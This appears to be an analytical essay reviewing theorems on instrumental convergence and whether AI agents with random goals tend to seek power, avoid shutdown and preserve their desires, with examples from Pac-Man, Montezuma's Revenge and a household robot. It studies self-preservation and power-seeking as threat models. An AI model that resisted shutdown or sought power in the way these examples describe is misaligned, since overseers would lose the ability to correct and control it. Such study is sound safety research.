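Tarsney builds instrumental reasoning into the definition of instrumental convergence. The agents are all expected-utility maximisers, and only their utility functions are randomly generated. This narrower class allows a stronger result. If one position extends the lotteries available from another in every direction, almost every such agent prefers the first and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. An agent that chooses outcomes at random would not take a risk for better options, because it doesn't care which outcomes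 are better. Turner and Tadepalli's result covers many more kinds of agent, but it doesn't explain in this way why an agent would want power.

Thorstad uses an imaginary place called Dreamland to argue against the 2021 theorem, which relies on set size. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem then face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If sophisticated agents would instead see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, counting states is a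 poor guide to what agents do.

The set-size reading more accurately describes what Theorem A.13 proves. Turner's practical point still holds, but it depends on a separate claim about the world, that an agent can reach most outcomes only by gaining or keeping power. That claim fails in Dreamland, where the agent has many states to choose from but no influence over anything outside it.

### Random outcomes and random actions

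The theorem may seem to prove too much, because it seems to imply that even an agent that chooses at random tends to survive, but pressing buttons at random usually gets Pac-Man killed.

The random agent in the theorem picks an outcome at random and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose Pac-Man must pass ten junctions to finish the first level, each with one safe turn and one fatal turn. Suppose also that the game has 100 possible endings, of which one is death on the first level and the other 99 are on later levels. If he turns at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finishing the first level, but if he picks one of the 100 endings at random and knows how to reach it, his chance is 99 in 100.

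Turner sees this gap as part of instrumental convergence. If most goals require the same few preparatory steps, random actions will usually miss those steps. If they didn't, most actions would be useful for most goals.

A tendency over actions can even be the opposite of a tendency over outcomes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. An agent that chooses its first action only by which has the highest reward will choose something other than climbing down under at least four times as many reward functions as it will climb down. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that every action except climbing down is fatal. The agent would then tend to die, even though climbing down and surviving is still optimal for most reward functions over later states.

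The results about outcomes therefore assume a good deal of competence, because C contains only what the agent can bring about. Turner argues that a planner that knows how to reach only some outcomes can still show the tendency, provided that the power-seeking plans it knows contain n copies of the other plans it knows. An agent that has never found a way past the first level, such as a learning algorithm that explores too little, doesn't meet this condition.

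### Imitation and built-in bias

Turner's main example of a procedure outside the theorem is imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy demonstrations. An imitator tends towards the behaviour it was shown, which in ordinary cases doesn't include seizing power. It doesn't compare expected utilities, so changing a utility function doesn't redirect it. Unusual outcomes may also be hard for it to reach. Turner points out that it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

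This exception depends on what we count as the parameter. An imitator ignores utility functions but responds to its demonstrations. Suppose it reaches each outcome as often as its demonstrators did, and they chose the ghost 80% of the time, the cherry 15% and the apple 5%. These percentages can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and the imitator is more likely to die than not in only two of them. With demonstrations as its parameter, the imitator is therefore 2-retargetable towards fruit, like the utility maximiser. If imitation is safer, one reason must be that people don't choose demonstrations by permuting percentages, which is the random-goals objection applied to data.

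The other exception is a rule with a built-in bias towards A. Suppose a maximiser adds a fixed bonus to the ghost's utility, whatever the utility function is. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a bonus of 3 changes nothing, since a ghost worth 5 rises only to 8, still below the fruit worth 10. With a bonus of 7, the agent also dies when the ghost is worth 5, so it dies under four of the six utility functions. With a bonus of 11, it dies under all six. A bias towards shutdown would likewise have to be large compared with the differences in utility between the options to change what the agent chooses.

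Quantilisers can have a bias of this kind if their base distribution isn't uniform. Suppose we take the base distribution from beginners, 90% of whom ran into the ghost while 5% reached each fruit. A quantiliser that samples from the top half of it runs into the ghost at least 80% of the time under all six utility functions. But one that samples only from the top 5% runs into the ghost only when that is the best outcome, so it again chooses fruit under most of the utility functions. Turner conjectured that the tendency extends to base distributions that give B enough probability.

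The same trade-off appears in practice. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantiliser, and concludes that the result is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Turner raises a related worry in an addendum to his post. If a quantiliser's typical output is harmless because it does nothing of interest, users will probably resample until they get one that does. Safety then depends on how safe those interesting outputs are.

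### Usefulness and retargetability

These exceptions suggest that we could avoid the tendency by building systems that are harder to redirect, but people want AI systems they can redirect. Turner and Tadepalli note that a good training method isn't restricted to one task, such as cleaning rooms, and they take this flexibility as a sign of retargetability. Turner expects easily retargetable processes to be more economically valuable for the same reason. In his post, he therefore attributes the difficulty of controlling utility-based agents more to how easily we can point them at the wrong thing than to how hard they maximise.

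The tension is real, but a system can be useful without being fully retargetable in the theorem's sense. A cleaning robot that we can send to any room is useful even if no choice of room makes it resist shutdown. Choosing a different room changes the outcome but never moves it between A and B.

But some useful tasks require the ability to reach B, so designers can't remove it without also losing the work they want done. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, we want a robotic cartographer to protect itself from being switched off. Turner adds that we probably want some capable agents to seek power on our behalf.

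## What does “most parameter settings” mean, and when is it a probability?

Under the retargetability theorem, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A within each finite orbit, but the theorem assumes nothing about how likely any setting is. A prediction about a real agent needs a probability, and therefore an assumption about where the agent's setting comes from.

### Turning the count into a probability

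Suppose the setting comes from an exchangeable distribution, which gives a setting and all its permuted versions the same probability. Drawing a setting then amounts to picking an orbit and then picking one of its members, each with the same chance. Let w(O) be the probability of orbit O and |O| the number of settings in it. As before, O_A contains the settings that favour A and O_B those that favour B. Then

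P(setting favours B) = sum over orbits of w(O) × |O_B| / |O|

≥ sum over orbits of w(O) × n × |O_A| / |O|

= n × P(setting favours A)

The middle step applies the theorem to each orbit separately. If the values are continuous, there are infinitely many orbits and the sum becomes an integral, but the argument is the same.

The weights w(O) can be anything. Take the Pac-Man maximiser and two orbits, the six arrangements of 10, 5, 0 and the three arrangements of 10, 10, 0. In the first orbit, the agent favours fruit in four arrangements and the ghost in two. In the second, it favours fruit only when both fruits are worth 10. The other two arrangements are ties between the ghost and one fruit, which the agent breaks at random. If the first orbit has probability 0.9, the agent favours fruit with probability 0.63 and the ghost with probability 0.30. If the first orbit has probability 0.2, the figures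 are 0.40 and 0.07. The probabilities depend heavily on the weights, but the agent is always at least twice as likely to favour fruit as to favour the ghost.

The probability does depend on the weights within an orbit. If the agent is certain to have the utilities 10, 5, 0, with the ghost worth 10, it favours death with probability 1. The theorem still holds, because four of the six permutations of those utilities favour staying alive.

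A forecast based on Turner and Tadepalli's approach doesn't require utilities to be independent or uniformly distributed, or large differences in utility to be more common than small ones. But it does require that, within an orbit, every assignment of values to outcomes is equally likely. If designers rule out some settings, the derivation still works as long as the remaining members of each orbit are equally likely.

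A one-to-one result needs a weaker assumption. If swapping the values of ghost and cherry turns every fatal choice into a choice of fruit, and the swap never changes a setting's probability, then fruit is at least as likely to be favoured as the ghost, even if the distribution treats the apple as special. Equal weights are sufficient but not necessary, since with a large n the conclusion can still hold when the weights are somewhat unequal.

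### Distributions in place of settings

Turner and Tadepalli state many of their results in a form that seems to avoid the assumption. As in the 2021 theorem, the parameter is a probability distribution D over utility functions, D can be any distribution, and the count is over D's permuted versions.

The majority of an orbit may not include the distribution that designers actually use. The household robot stayed on under two of the three distributions in its orbit, but not under the one its designers used, which always gave the highest reward to the off state.

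We could treat the three distributions as equally likely. Averaging them with equal weights gives a single distribution in which all six arrangements of the robot's rewards have the same probability, so it is exchangeable. Moving from settings to distributions therefore brings back the assumption it seemed to avoid, and moving again to distributions over distributions would do the same.

The version with distributions is also weaker when D is exchangeable. D is then the only member of its orbit, so the inequality shows only that D does not favour A, and the factor n is lost. To recover it, we have to count settings inside D, as in the derivation above.

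### Settings that favour neither

The theorem's two counts leave out ties, so "most" can be misleading. The satisficer from the earlier table accepts any outcome worth at least 3 and picks at random among those. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, it behaves as follows.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance of ghost | Chance of fruit | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ½ | ½ | Neither |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ½ | ½ | Neither |
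| 5 | 10 | 0 | ½ | ½ | Neither |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | ½ | ½ | Neither |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Fruit |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

For the satisficer, fruit is strictly ahead in two of the six arrangements, the ghost is ahead in none, and four are ties. The required inequality is 2 ≥ n × 0, which holds for every n, so by this measure the satisficer's tendency is stronger than the maximiser's. Yet if all six arrangements are equally likely, the satisficer favours fruit with probability only one third. In the caption to their table of this agent, Turner and Tadepalli give the share of arrangements that strictly favour fruit as two thirds. That is right for the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent beside it, but not for the satisficer.

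They do prove that if the tendency holds with factor n, then B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. With n = 2 this share is two thirds, but it includes ties, so no minimum share follows for settings that strictly favour B. For example, if the satisficer's threshold is raised to 11, no outcome is good enough. Under the formal definition, it then picks the ghost and fruit with probability 0 each, so all six arrangements are ties and the tendency holds even though no setting favours fruit.

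### Majorities that go round in a circle

Majorities of the form "most settings favour B over A" can form a cycle, so they don't always rank the options. For example, an agent might have three options, X, Y and Z, and a parameter whose possible values, 1, 2 and 3, form a single orbit.

| Parameter | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Chance of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
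| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is more likely than Y under parameters 2 and 3, Y is more likely than Z under 1 and 3, and Z is more likely than X under 1 and 2. Each comparison holds under two of the three parameters, and together they form a circle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where three voters with different rankings produce circular majorities. The agent also meets the theorem's conditions. It is 2-retargetable from Y to X because Y is more likely than X only under parameter 1, and swapping 1 with either 2 or 3 makes X more likely.

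These tendencies are therefore not necessarily transitive. Even if most settings favour survival over shutdown, and most favour gathering resources over merely surviving, it does not follow that most favour gathering resources over shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli prove only a limited kind of transitivity. If most settings favour B over A, then most also favour D over C, provided that under every setting D is at least as likely as B and C is at most as likely as A.

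A reader pointed out the cycle in an online discussion of the paper and proposed comparing averages instead of counts. To compare options A and B, this method adds up each one's probabilities across the orbit, leaving out any settings where the two tie. B beats A by a factor of n if its total is at least n times A's in every orbit. In the example, X, Y and Z all have a total of 1, so they rank equally and the cycle disappears.

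This comparison needs a stronger kind of retargetability. If A leads by some margin, the permutation must give B a lead at least as large. The cyclic agent fails this test, since Y leads X by 2/6 under parameter 1, but X never leads Y by more than 1/6. The earlier agent that always goes for the ghost under two utility functions and chooses fruit 51% of the time under the other four also fails. It favours fruit under four of the six utility functions, but its probabilities summed over all six are 3.96 for death and 2.04 for fruit.

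The reader also saw a case for keeping ties in the totals, which would let the factors multiply along a chain. With ties kept, the satisficer's totals are 4 for fruit and 2 for the ghost. Turner welcomed the proposal, agreed with the parts that could be checked in about ten minutes, and suggested writing it up with a fuller example and more justification.

If the totals include ties, B's total is at least n times A's in every orbit exactly when every exchangeable distribution makes B at least n times as likely as A. Forecasting the agent's behaviour requires the totals, because they measure how often the agent ends up in B, while the count only measures in how many parameter settings B is more likely than A.

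The agents that choose only by expected utility pass this test whenever B contains n non-overlapping copies of A. Under an exchangeable distribution, each copy is as likely on average as A, so together they are n times as likely. This is why all six agents in the earlier table died one time in three. Strict maximisers also avoid the cycle, because when every probability is 0 or 1, adding up probabilities and counting settings lead to the same one-to-one comparisons, and totals cannot form a cycle.

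### Ignorance as a reason for symmetry

Tarsney justifies treating all the members of an orbit as equally likely as a way of expressing ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. So any assignment of utilities should be as probable as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped. This applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities if there is no more reason to expect one than another.

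Tarsney calls exchangeable distributions symmetric, and justifies the two lesser conditions in a similar way. One, called regularity, is that the distribution doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions, since an ignorant observer has no basis for doing so. The other excludes systems that value all outcomes equally, since they would in effect have no goals.

Regularity matters when one option includes everything another offers. Suppose going right offers every lottery that going left does, plus one that is better than all the others for some goals. No expected-utility maximiser has a reason to prefer left. Regularity guarantees some chance that the agent prefers the extra lottery to all the others, so an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to go right.

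Symmetry is needed when the options on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left, but not the original options themselves. Symmetry implies that the agent is at least as likely to go right as left, but the two can be equally likely. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down gives the agent more options. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, one with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. Tarsney gets a strict majority only by also requiring that the agent can shift each lottery in the copy slightly in any direction.

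The appeal to ignorance is sound for an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals, since that observer has no grounds for expecting 10, 5, 0 rather than 5, 10, 0. But the resulting probability reflects what that observer knows, and it changes when the observer learns more. Learning that the designers rewarded fruit and penalised collisions with ghosts is enough to break the symmetry.

Tarsney encounters this when considering agents that care about their own actions as well as outcomes. Such an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, whatever its results. Tarsney suggests that, under complete ignorance, this dislike is as likely as a corresponding attraction to power, so a tendency to seek power may remain on balance. But if a developer deliberately trains an agent to dislike seizing control, everyone has a reason to expect that dislike. The random-goals objection is that people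 who build AI systems are never completely ignorant in this way.

### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney proves that even if we are completely ignorant of an agent's goals and treat them as random, no ranking of all possible situations, by power or by anything else, can always predict what the agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence.

Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each, or boost one to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. If one agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, eliminating the bad outcome has an expected utility of 1, and boosting a good one has an expected utility of only 4/5. If a second agent values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, eliminating a bad outcome has an expected utility of 1/2, and boosting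 the good one has an expected utility of 3/5. Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please, since it mainly wants to avoid the worst case. The second is hard to please and mainly wants a better chance of the best case.

Either kind of agent can be drawn from a symmetric distribution, because any of the three outcomes can be the odd one out. But the two kinds come from different orbits. All three arrangements of 1, 1, 0 favour eliminating, and all three arrangements of 1, 0, 0 favour boosting. The earlier derivation worked for any weights on the orbits because every orbit favoured the same choice, whereas here the answer depends on the weights. These two distributions aren't regular, since they put no weight on other utility functions, but Tarsney can approximate them as closely as necessary with regular distributions.

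Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0, and the middle one x. Eliminating the worst is worth (1 + x)/2, and boosting the best is worth (3 + x)/5. The agent therefore eliminates the worst if x is above 1/3 and boosts the best if x is below 1/3. To predict which choice is more common, we would need to know how often x is above 1/3 among agents.

Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power may not be much use for predicting behaviour, except for agents with a good chance of controlling almost everything. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser could do better. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless getting it requires large sacrifices or the agent's prospects are already excellent. The argument is relatively uninformative about future AI systems if they instead have many rivals, and pursuing power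 means taking risks and giving up other things they might want.

### Random desires with weaker biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires but finds much less support for instrumental convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are sampled at random under three conditions. We expect every possible world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well on average. A world is as likely to exceed this average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes others.

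Unlike exchangeability, these conditions require independence but allow Sia's feelings about some worlds to vary more widely than her feelings about others.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. The proof pairs sets of desires, much as the retargetability theorem pairs utility functions, but it uses mirror images instead of swaps. Each set of desires has a mirror image in which every world that was above average by some amount is below average by the same amount. The two sets are equally probable, and they give Sia opposite preferences between any two acts.

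With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the values of all worlds come independently from the same bell curve, and no two acts can lead to the same world, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of its possible results, adding the squares and taking the square root. A guaranteed result scores 1 and a coin toss between two results scores about 0.71. A gamble's expected utility is rarely extreme because it averages over several worlds. A guaranteed result is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best available. The bias can be small. In one illustration, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

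Decisions with several stages produce two further biases.

Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first one only one time in five.

She also tends to preserve her desires. If she keeps them, she can choose prize a or prize b later, but if she changes them, she will certainly choose a. Two of the three possible worlds therefore follow from keeping her desires. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. This is the same two-to-one count as Pac-Man's fruit and ghost, so the paper partly confirms the theorems' reasoning about options.

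Gallow disagrees with them about what counts as power. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A preference for further choices is therefore different from a preference for survival. Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

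A reader of an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* defended instrumental convergence by arguing that most agents with random desires would gain technology and resources early, because these give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that plans that seek power are more numerous but also less predictable, which creates two opposing biases, and that it is hard to know which is stronger in a given decision.

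The reader then objected that we can infer little about what Sia does first from even odds between any two complete plans. If Pac-Man's utilities are random, he has an even chance of preferring the ghost to each fruit, taken alone. He still avoids the ghost two times in three, because he does so whenever he prefers the cherry or the apple to it. Similarly, almost all the best plans could begin with improving technology, even if no single plan has an advantage over any other.

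The reader also described a case meant to remove both biases. The environment is fully predictable, and improving technology adds no actions but makes each later change to the world ten times as large. Whether this helps Sia depends on the third condition. If her feelings about different worlds are independent, larger changes lead her to different worlds with no better prospects. If she values similar worlds similarly, larger changes give her access to a wider range of values, and most random desires could favour improving technology first.

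Independence is the least plausible of the three conditions, because an agent pleased with 1,000 paperclips would presumably be about as pleased with 1,001. Gallow defended the distribution as the most natural one available, said he chose it out of charity to the thesis, and invited critics to suggest a better one.

Exchangeability has a milder form of the same problem. It allows the values an agent assigns to different outcomes to be correlated, but every pair must be equally correlated, so it can't describe agents that care about fruit in general. Suppose half the agents value both fruits at 10 and the ghost at 0, and the other half do the opposite. Each outcome is worth 10 to half the agents, so no outcome has an advantage over another. Yet half of these agents die, compared with a third under an exchangeable distribution.

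## Do the conclusions depend on how outcomes are described?

The retargetability theorem counts arrangements of values over a list of outcomes. Somebody has to write that list and choose which permutations to apply to it, and different choices can give opposite results for the same agent in the same situation. Turner and Tadepalli show this with the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### One game, two lists

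If every first move except "down" is fatal, most reward functions over the five first moves lead to death. If the reward depends instead on which screen the agent sees 1,000 steps later, most reward functions favour "down", because the agent can reach far more screens by climbing down than by dying.

Both counts are correct, because they are about different parameter settings. But a claim that most reward functions favour survival needs to specify which list of outcomes it uses. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, and less useful in practice. That seems right, since people rarely want an agent to press a particular button for its own sake, but the theorem does not establish this fact about what people want.

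They also work out how strongly agents tend to leave the first room. Let O_leave be the screens that the agent can see at step 1,000 only if it has left the room, and let O_stay be all the other screens it can reach by then. For an agent that brings about the final screen with the highest reward, the tendency to leave has a factor of at least

n = |O_leave| / |O_stay|, rounded down

To prove this, they swap all the screens in O_stay with an equally large block of screens in O_leave, then with another block that doesn't overlap the first, and so on until too few screens remain to fill a block. Each block is a copy of O_stay, and n is the number of copies. If O_stay had 1,000 screens and O_leave had 50,500, n would be 50, so at least 50 times as many reward functions would favour leaving as staying. Turner and Tadepalli don't calculate n for the real game, but they argue that it is large because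 leaving the room gives access to more places, scores and combinations of items.

An agent could leave the room, come back and wait, and end up with a screen it could have reached without leaving. The proof counts that screen in O_stay. This can only understate the tendency to leave, so the result still holds.

The size of n depends on treating every screen as a separate outcome. In another calculation, Turner and Tadepalli let the reward depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room finishes with a key or nothing, while a player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch, just an amulet, or nothing. Swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three items gives three copies, so the guaranteed factor is 3, however many screens the game has.

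### Splitting shutdown into five outcomes

Listing the outcomes differently can also reverse the majority. If the household robot picks the best of its three outcomes, and their utilities are distinct, it stays on in two thirds of the orbit.

Now suppose the robot can switch off with its arm in any of five positions, and we list these as five separate outcomes. There are seven outcomes in total, and each has the highest utility in one seventh of the 5,040 arrangements. The robot therefore shuts down in five sevenths of the arrangements, though neither the robot nor the house has changed.

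These counts can't both become probabilities. If the seven utilities are different and exchangeable, the value of shutting down is the highest of five numbers. This gives it an advantage over the kitchen, so the three values in the shorter list are not exchangeable.

The choice of permutations matters too. Suppose we keep all seven outcomes, but the designers don't care about the arm and always give the five ways of being off the same utility. Swapping the kitchen's utility with that of a single arm position then usually produces a function the designers would never choose, so the theorem's "staying allowed" condition fails. To recover the two-thirds majority, we have to swap the kitchen's utility with the shared utility of all five arm positions, which means permuting three groups of outcomes instead of seven individual outcomes.

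Splitting shutdown into five outcomes makes it more likely to be the best option only if the robot can choose between the five arm positions. If the arm drops into a random position when the power goes off, shutting down is a single lottery, worth the average of the five utilities. With utilities of 1 to 7, shutting down is then the best option only if the kitchen and the hall are both worth 4 or less, which is true in two sevenths of the arrangements.

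For shutdown to gain an advantage, the list must also divide being off more finely than being on. If we record the arm's position in the kitchen and the hall as well, there are 15 outcomes, and the robot is on in ten of them. It therefore stays on in two thirds of the arrangements, as before.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a similar problem in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on its edge) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners are on the edge. The probability is one third if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random. It is one half if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle.

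"Most reward functions" has no definite meaning until we list the outcomes, just as "a random chord" in Bertrand's problem has none until we say how the chord is chosen. The comparison isn't exact, because Bertrand's answers are probabilities and the theorem gives only counts. The counts for different lists conflict only if we also apply the principle of indifference and treat every member of an orbit as equally likely. If someone actually draws Bertrand's chord by spinning a pointer twice to choose the endpoints, the answer is one third. Learning how real agents get their goals might likewise help us determine which list to use.

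### Does the agent's design settle the list?

In *MDPs are not subjective* (2021), Turner argues that the agent's design determines the outcomes. Some critics had claimed that the power-seeking theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. For example, if we described Pac-Man's death as an enormous number of different states that look alike to us, most reward functions would favour dying.

Turner replies that an agent in training receives its observations in a specific format, such as game screens, and acts through a specific set of outputs. The observation format, the outputs and the rules of the game determine the states. Anyone who says that death is really "5 googolplex" states is claiming that reward functions could distinguish between all of them. We can check this claim, and it is false for Pac-Man. If it were true, optimal agents would tend to die.

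This is a good answer to arbitrary splitting, because we can check whether the household robot's sensors record the position of its arm. The post also appeared on a forum, as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, and a commenter there argued that the subjective choice had only moved to the agent's interface. A designer could give Pac-Man three states: the start, the ghost and permanent survival. Going right would then lead to only one final state, so it would no longer be true that most goals favor survival. The commenter expected designers to reject such a crude interface because the agent would play badly, and expected reasonable interfaces to lead mostly to the same conclusions about power-seeking.

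Turner answered that no single interface has to be the correct one. To predict how future agents will behave, we can consider which interfaces designers might use and which goals they would probably assign with each, then apply the theory. Turner found it plausible that the interface would make little difference in practice, but did not argue for this.

Another commenter, ofer, raised a harder case in which a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, so the student's possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If the states have independent and identically distributed rewards, every state in the tree has the same power, so adding a record that affects nothing else removes the tendency to seek power.

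Ofer suspected that the real world contains many such records. A security camera might make one, and under deterministic, reversible laws of physics, the present state generally preserves information about past actions. Turner replied that a camera is different because a dead agent can't affect what the camera films. To remove the tendency, the log has to keep recording the agent's chosen actions even after the agent is destroyed.

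Turner accepted that with such a log, the tendency disappears if rewards can depend on the log in any way. But the goals people want to give agents are "generally very structured", and a goal that ignores the log favours survival as much as it did before. This is a sensible reason to leave the log out of the list, but it relies on facts about which goals people choose. Counting over whole orbits was supposed to make such facts unnecessary.

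### Actions, images and final states

Turner has also calculated how much the tendency changes with what a utility function can depend on. In his example, an agent looks at a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later moves have no effect. The table compares flipping the first pixel with flipping the second in a two-by-two-pixel image.

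| What utility can depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Guaranteed majority for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions and images | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | None (even split) |
| All images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | About 3 × 10²⁹ to 1 |
| Final image only | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |

If utility can depend on actions, a dead agent still has 49 moves to choose, and each sequence of pointless moves counts as a separate outcome, so death allows as many outcomes as survival. Turner concludes that most optimal behaviour would look like "random twitching". If utility depends only on the images, all the dead agent's moves lead to the same sequence of images, so survival has an enormous majority, 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 for images of 100 by 100 pixels.

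The last row is for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward and stays in its final state forever. The majority is 8 to 1, rather than the 16 to 1 that Turner gives. Turner counts all 16 possible patterns of a two-by-two image, but every move flips exactly one pixel, so after a fixed number of moves the number of black pixels is either always even or always odd, and only eight patterns are possible.

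The game is the same in all three rows, so most of the 10²⁹ to 1 majority comes from how finely the list divides outcomes. The size of that majority is therefore not strong evidence about a real agent.

A reader asked Turner whether this meant we could prevent power-seeking by letting agents observe their own actions. They pointed out that many utility functions over actions and images ignore the actions, and that agents with those functions would still want to survive. The even split arises because permuting such a function usually produces one that assigns arbitrary values to a dead agent's moves. If we allow only functions that ignore actions, these permutations lead outside the allowed set, and most functions favor survival again.

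### Rewards built from features

Designers rarely choose a separate reward for every state. They reward features such as points or touchdowns, so the same few features determine the rewards of many states. Turner has studied what happens when we permute the weights of these features instead of the rewards of individual states.

In one small grid, going left leads to two final states and going right leads to three. Three states can contain only one separate copy of two states, so the theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good for at least half of each orbit. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape drawn on the agent's square. The agent can reach a triangle on the left, and a circle or a star on the right. The right side now contains two copies of the left, so describing outcomes by shape raises the guarantee from at least half of each orbit to at least two thirds.

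The conclusion can fail when outcomes are described by coordinates. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's horizontal and vertical positions. Going left leads to the positions (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates doesn't change any number's sign, so neither side contains a copy of the other. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left. Swapping these weights changes nothing, so their orbit has a single member, which favours left. If both weights are 1, the orbit also has a single member, which favours right.

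Turner gives a test for whether a choice of features preserves a symmetry between states. We can relabel the states and then read off their features, or read off the features and then relabel those. If both orders always give the same result, the features preserve the symmetry. The shapes pass this test, but the coordinates don't.

Describing outcomes by features can also hide how many options an agent has. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are just two weights to swap, so the split is one to one. Turner points out that this can happen even if the majority over individual states is a thousand to one.

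Sometimes permuting the weights in an agent's goal hardly affects whether it seeks power. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* for a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather that resource, and it has to survive to do so. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. Power-seeking therefore depends on whether any weight is positive, which is the same throughout an orbit because permutations only rearrange the weights.

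### Chance and cycles

The proofs about larger sets of options require exact copies, and random events can prevent an exact match. Ofer argued that the 2021 theorems generally don't apply to environments with random events, and that they can also fail if an agent can go round in cycles or undo its actions. Ofer also complained that readers must understand about twenty formal definitions to see this. Turner and colleagues present symmetries in the environment as a sufficient condition for their results, and Turner replied that the theorems hold for any finite Markov decision process with those symmetries. Turner agreed that one sentence in an earlier draft was badly worded.

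The 2021 result about which action is optimal assumes that the agent can reach the states after each action only by taking that action. This assumption fails if the agent can undo its actions. For example, if the household robot could return from the kitchen to its dock, it could stay on now and still shut down later.

The conclusion can still be true. In the earlier arrangement, the off state is worth 3, the kitchen 1 and the hall 2, with a discount rate of 0.9. Visiting the kitchen, returning to the dock and then shutting down gives the robot a total of 1 + 0 + 24.3 = 25.3, compared with 30 for shutting down immediately. The new route doesn't change the best first move in any of the six arrangements, so four still favour staying on.

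Ofer's example of a cycle is a stronger objection to the idea that agents seek power. An agent can stay where it is forever or move to one of four final states. Staying preserves all its options, so its current state has the most power. But if all five states have different rewards and the agent is patient, it prefers to leave in four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards. Turner replied that one of the 2021 theorems correctly predicts this, because it compares the four final states with the one starting state. Like the school-leaver's choice, the example contradicts only the looser claim that agents move toward states with more power.

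The objections about cycles and undoing actions apply to the 2021 theorems and to their extension in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix. They don't apply to the general retargetability theorem, which doesn't involve states or moves between them. The objection about random events still partly applies, because the results for agents that choose by expected utility require lotteries with matching probabilities.

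Suppose Pac-Man has a 1% chance of running into a ghost on the right, whichever fruit he heads for. Certain death is not a relabelled version of a 99% chance of fruit, so the right side contains no copy of the left. But a utility maximiser is still retargetable, because it goes left only if the ghost has the highest utility, and swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's makes it go right. The general theorem therefore still gives a two-to-one majority for going right. When there are no exact copies, we have to check each case separately, because the majority can also favour going left. It did in the earlier example, where Pac-Man could choose only between two 70–30 gambles over the fruits and most arrangements favoured the ghost.

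### Can a designer send agents to Dreamland?

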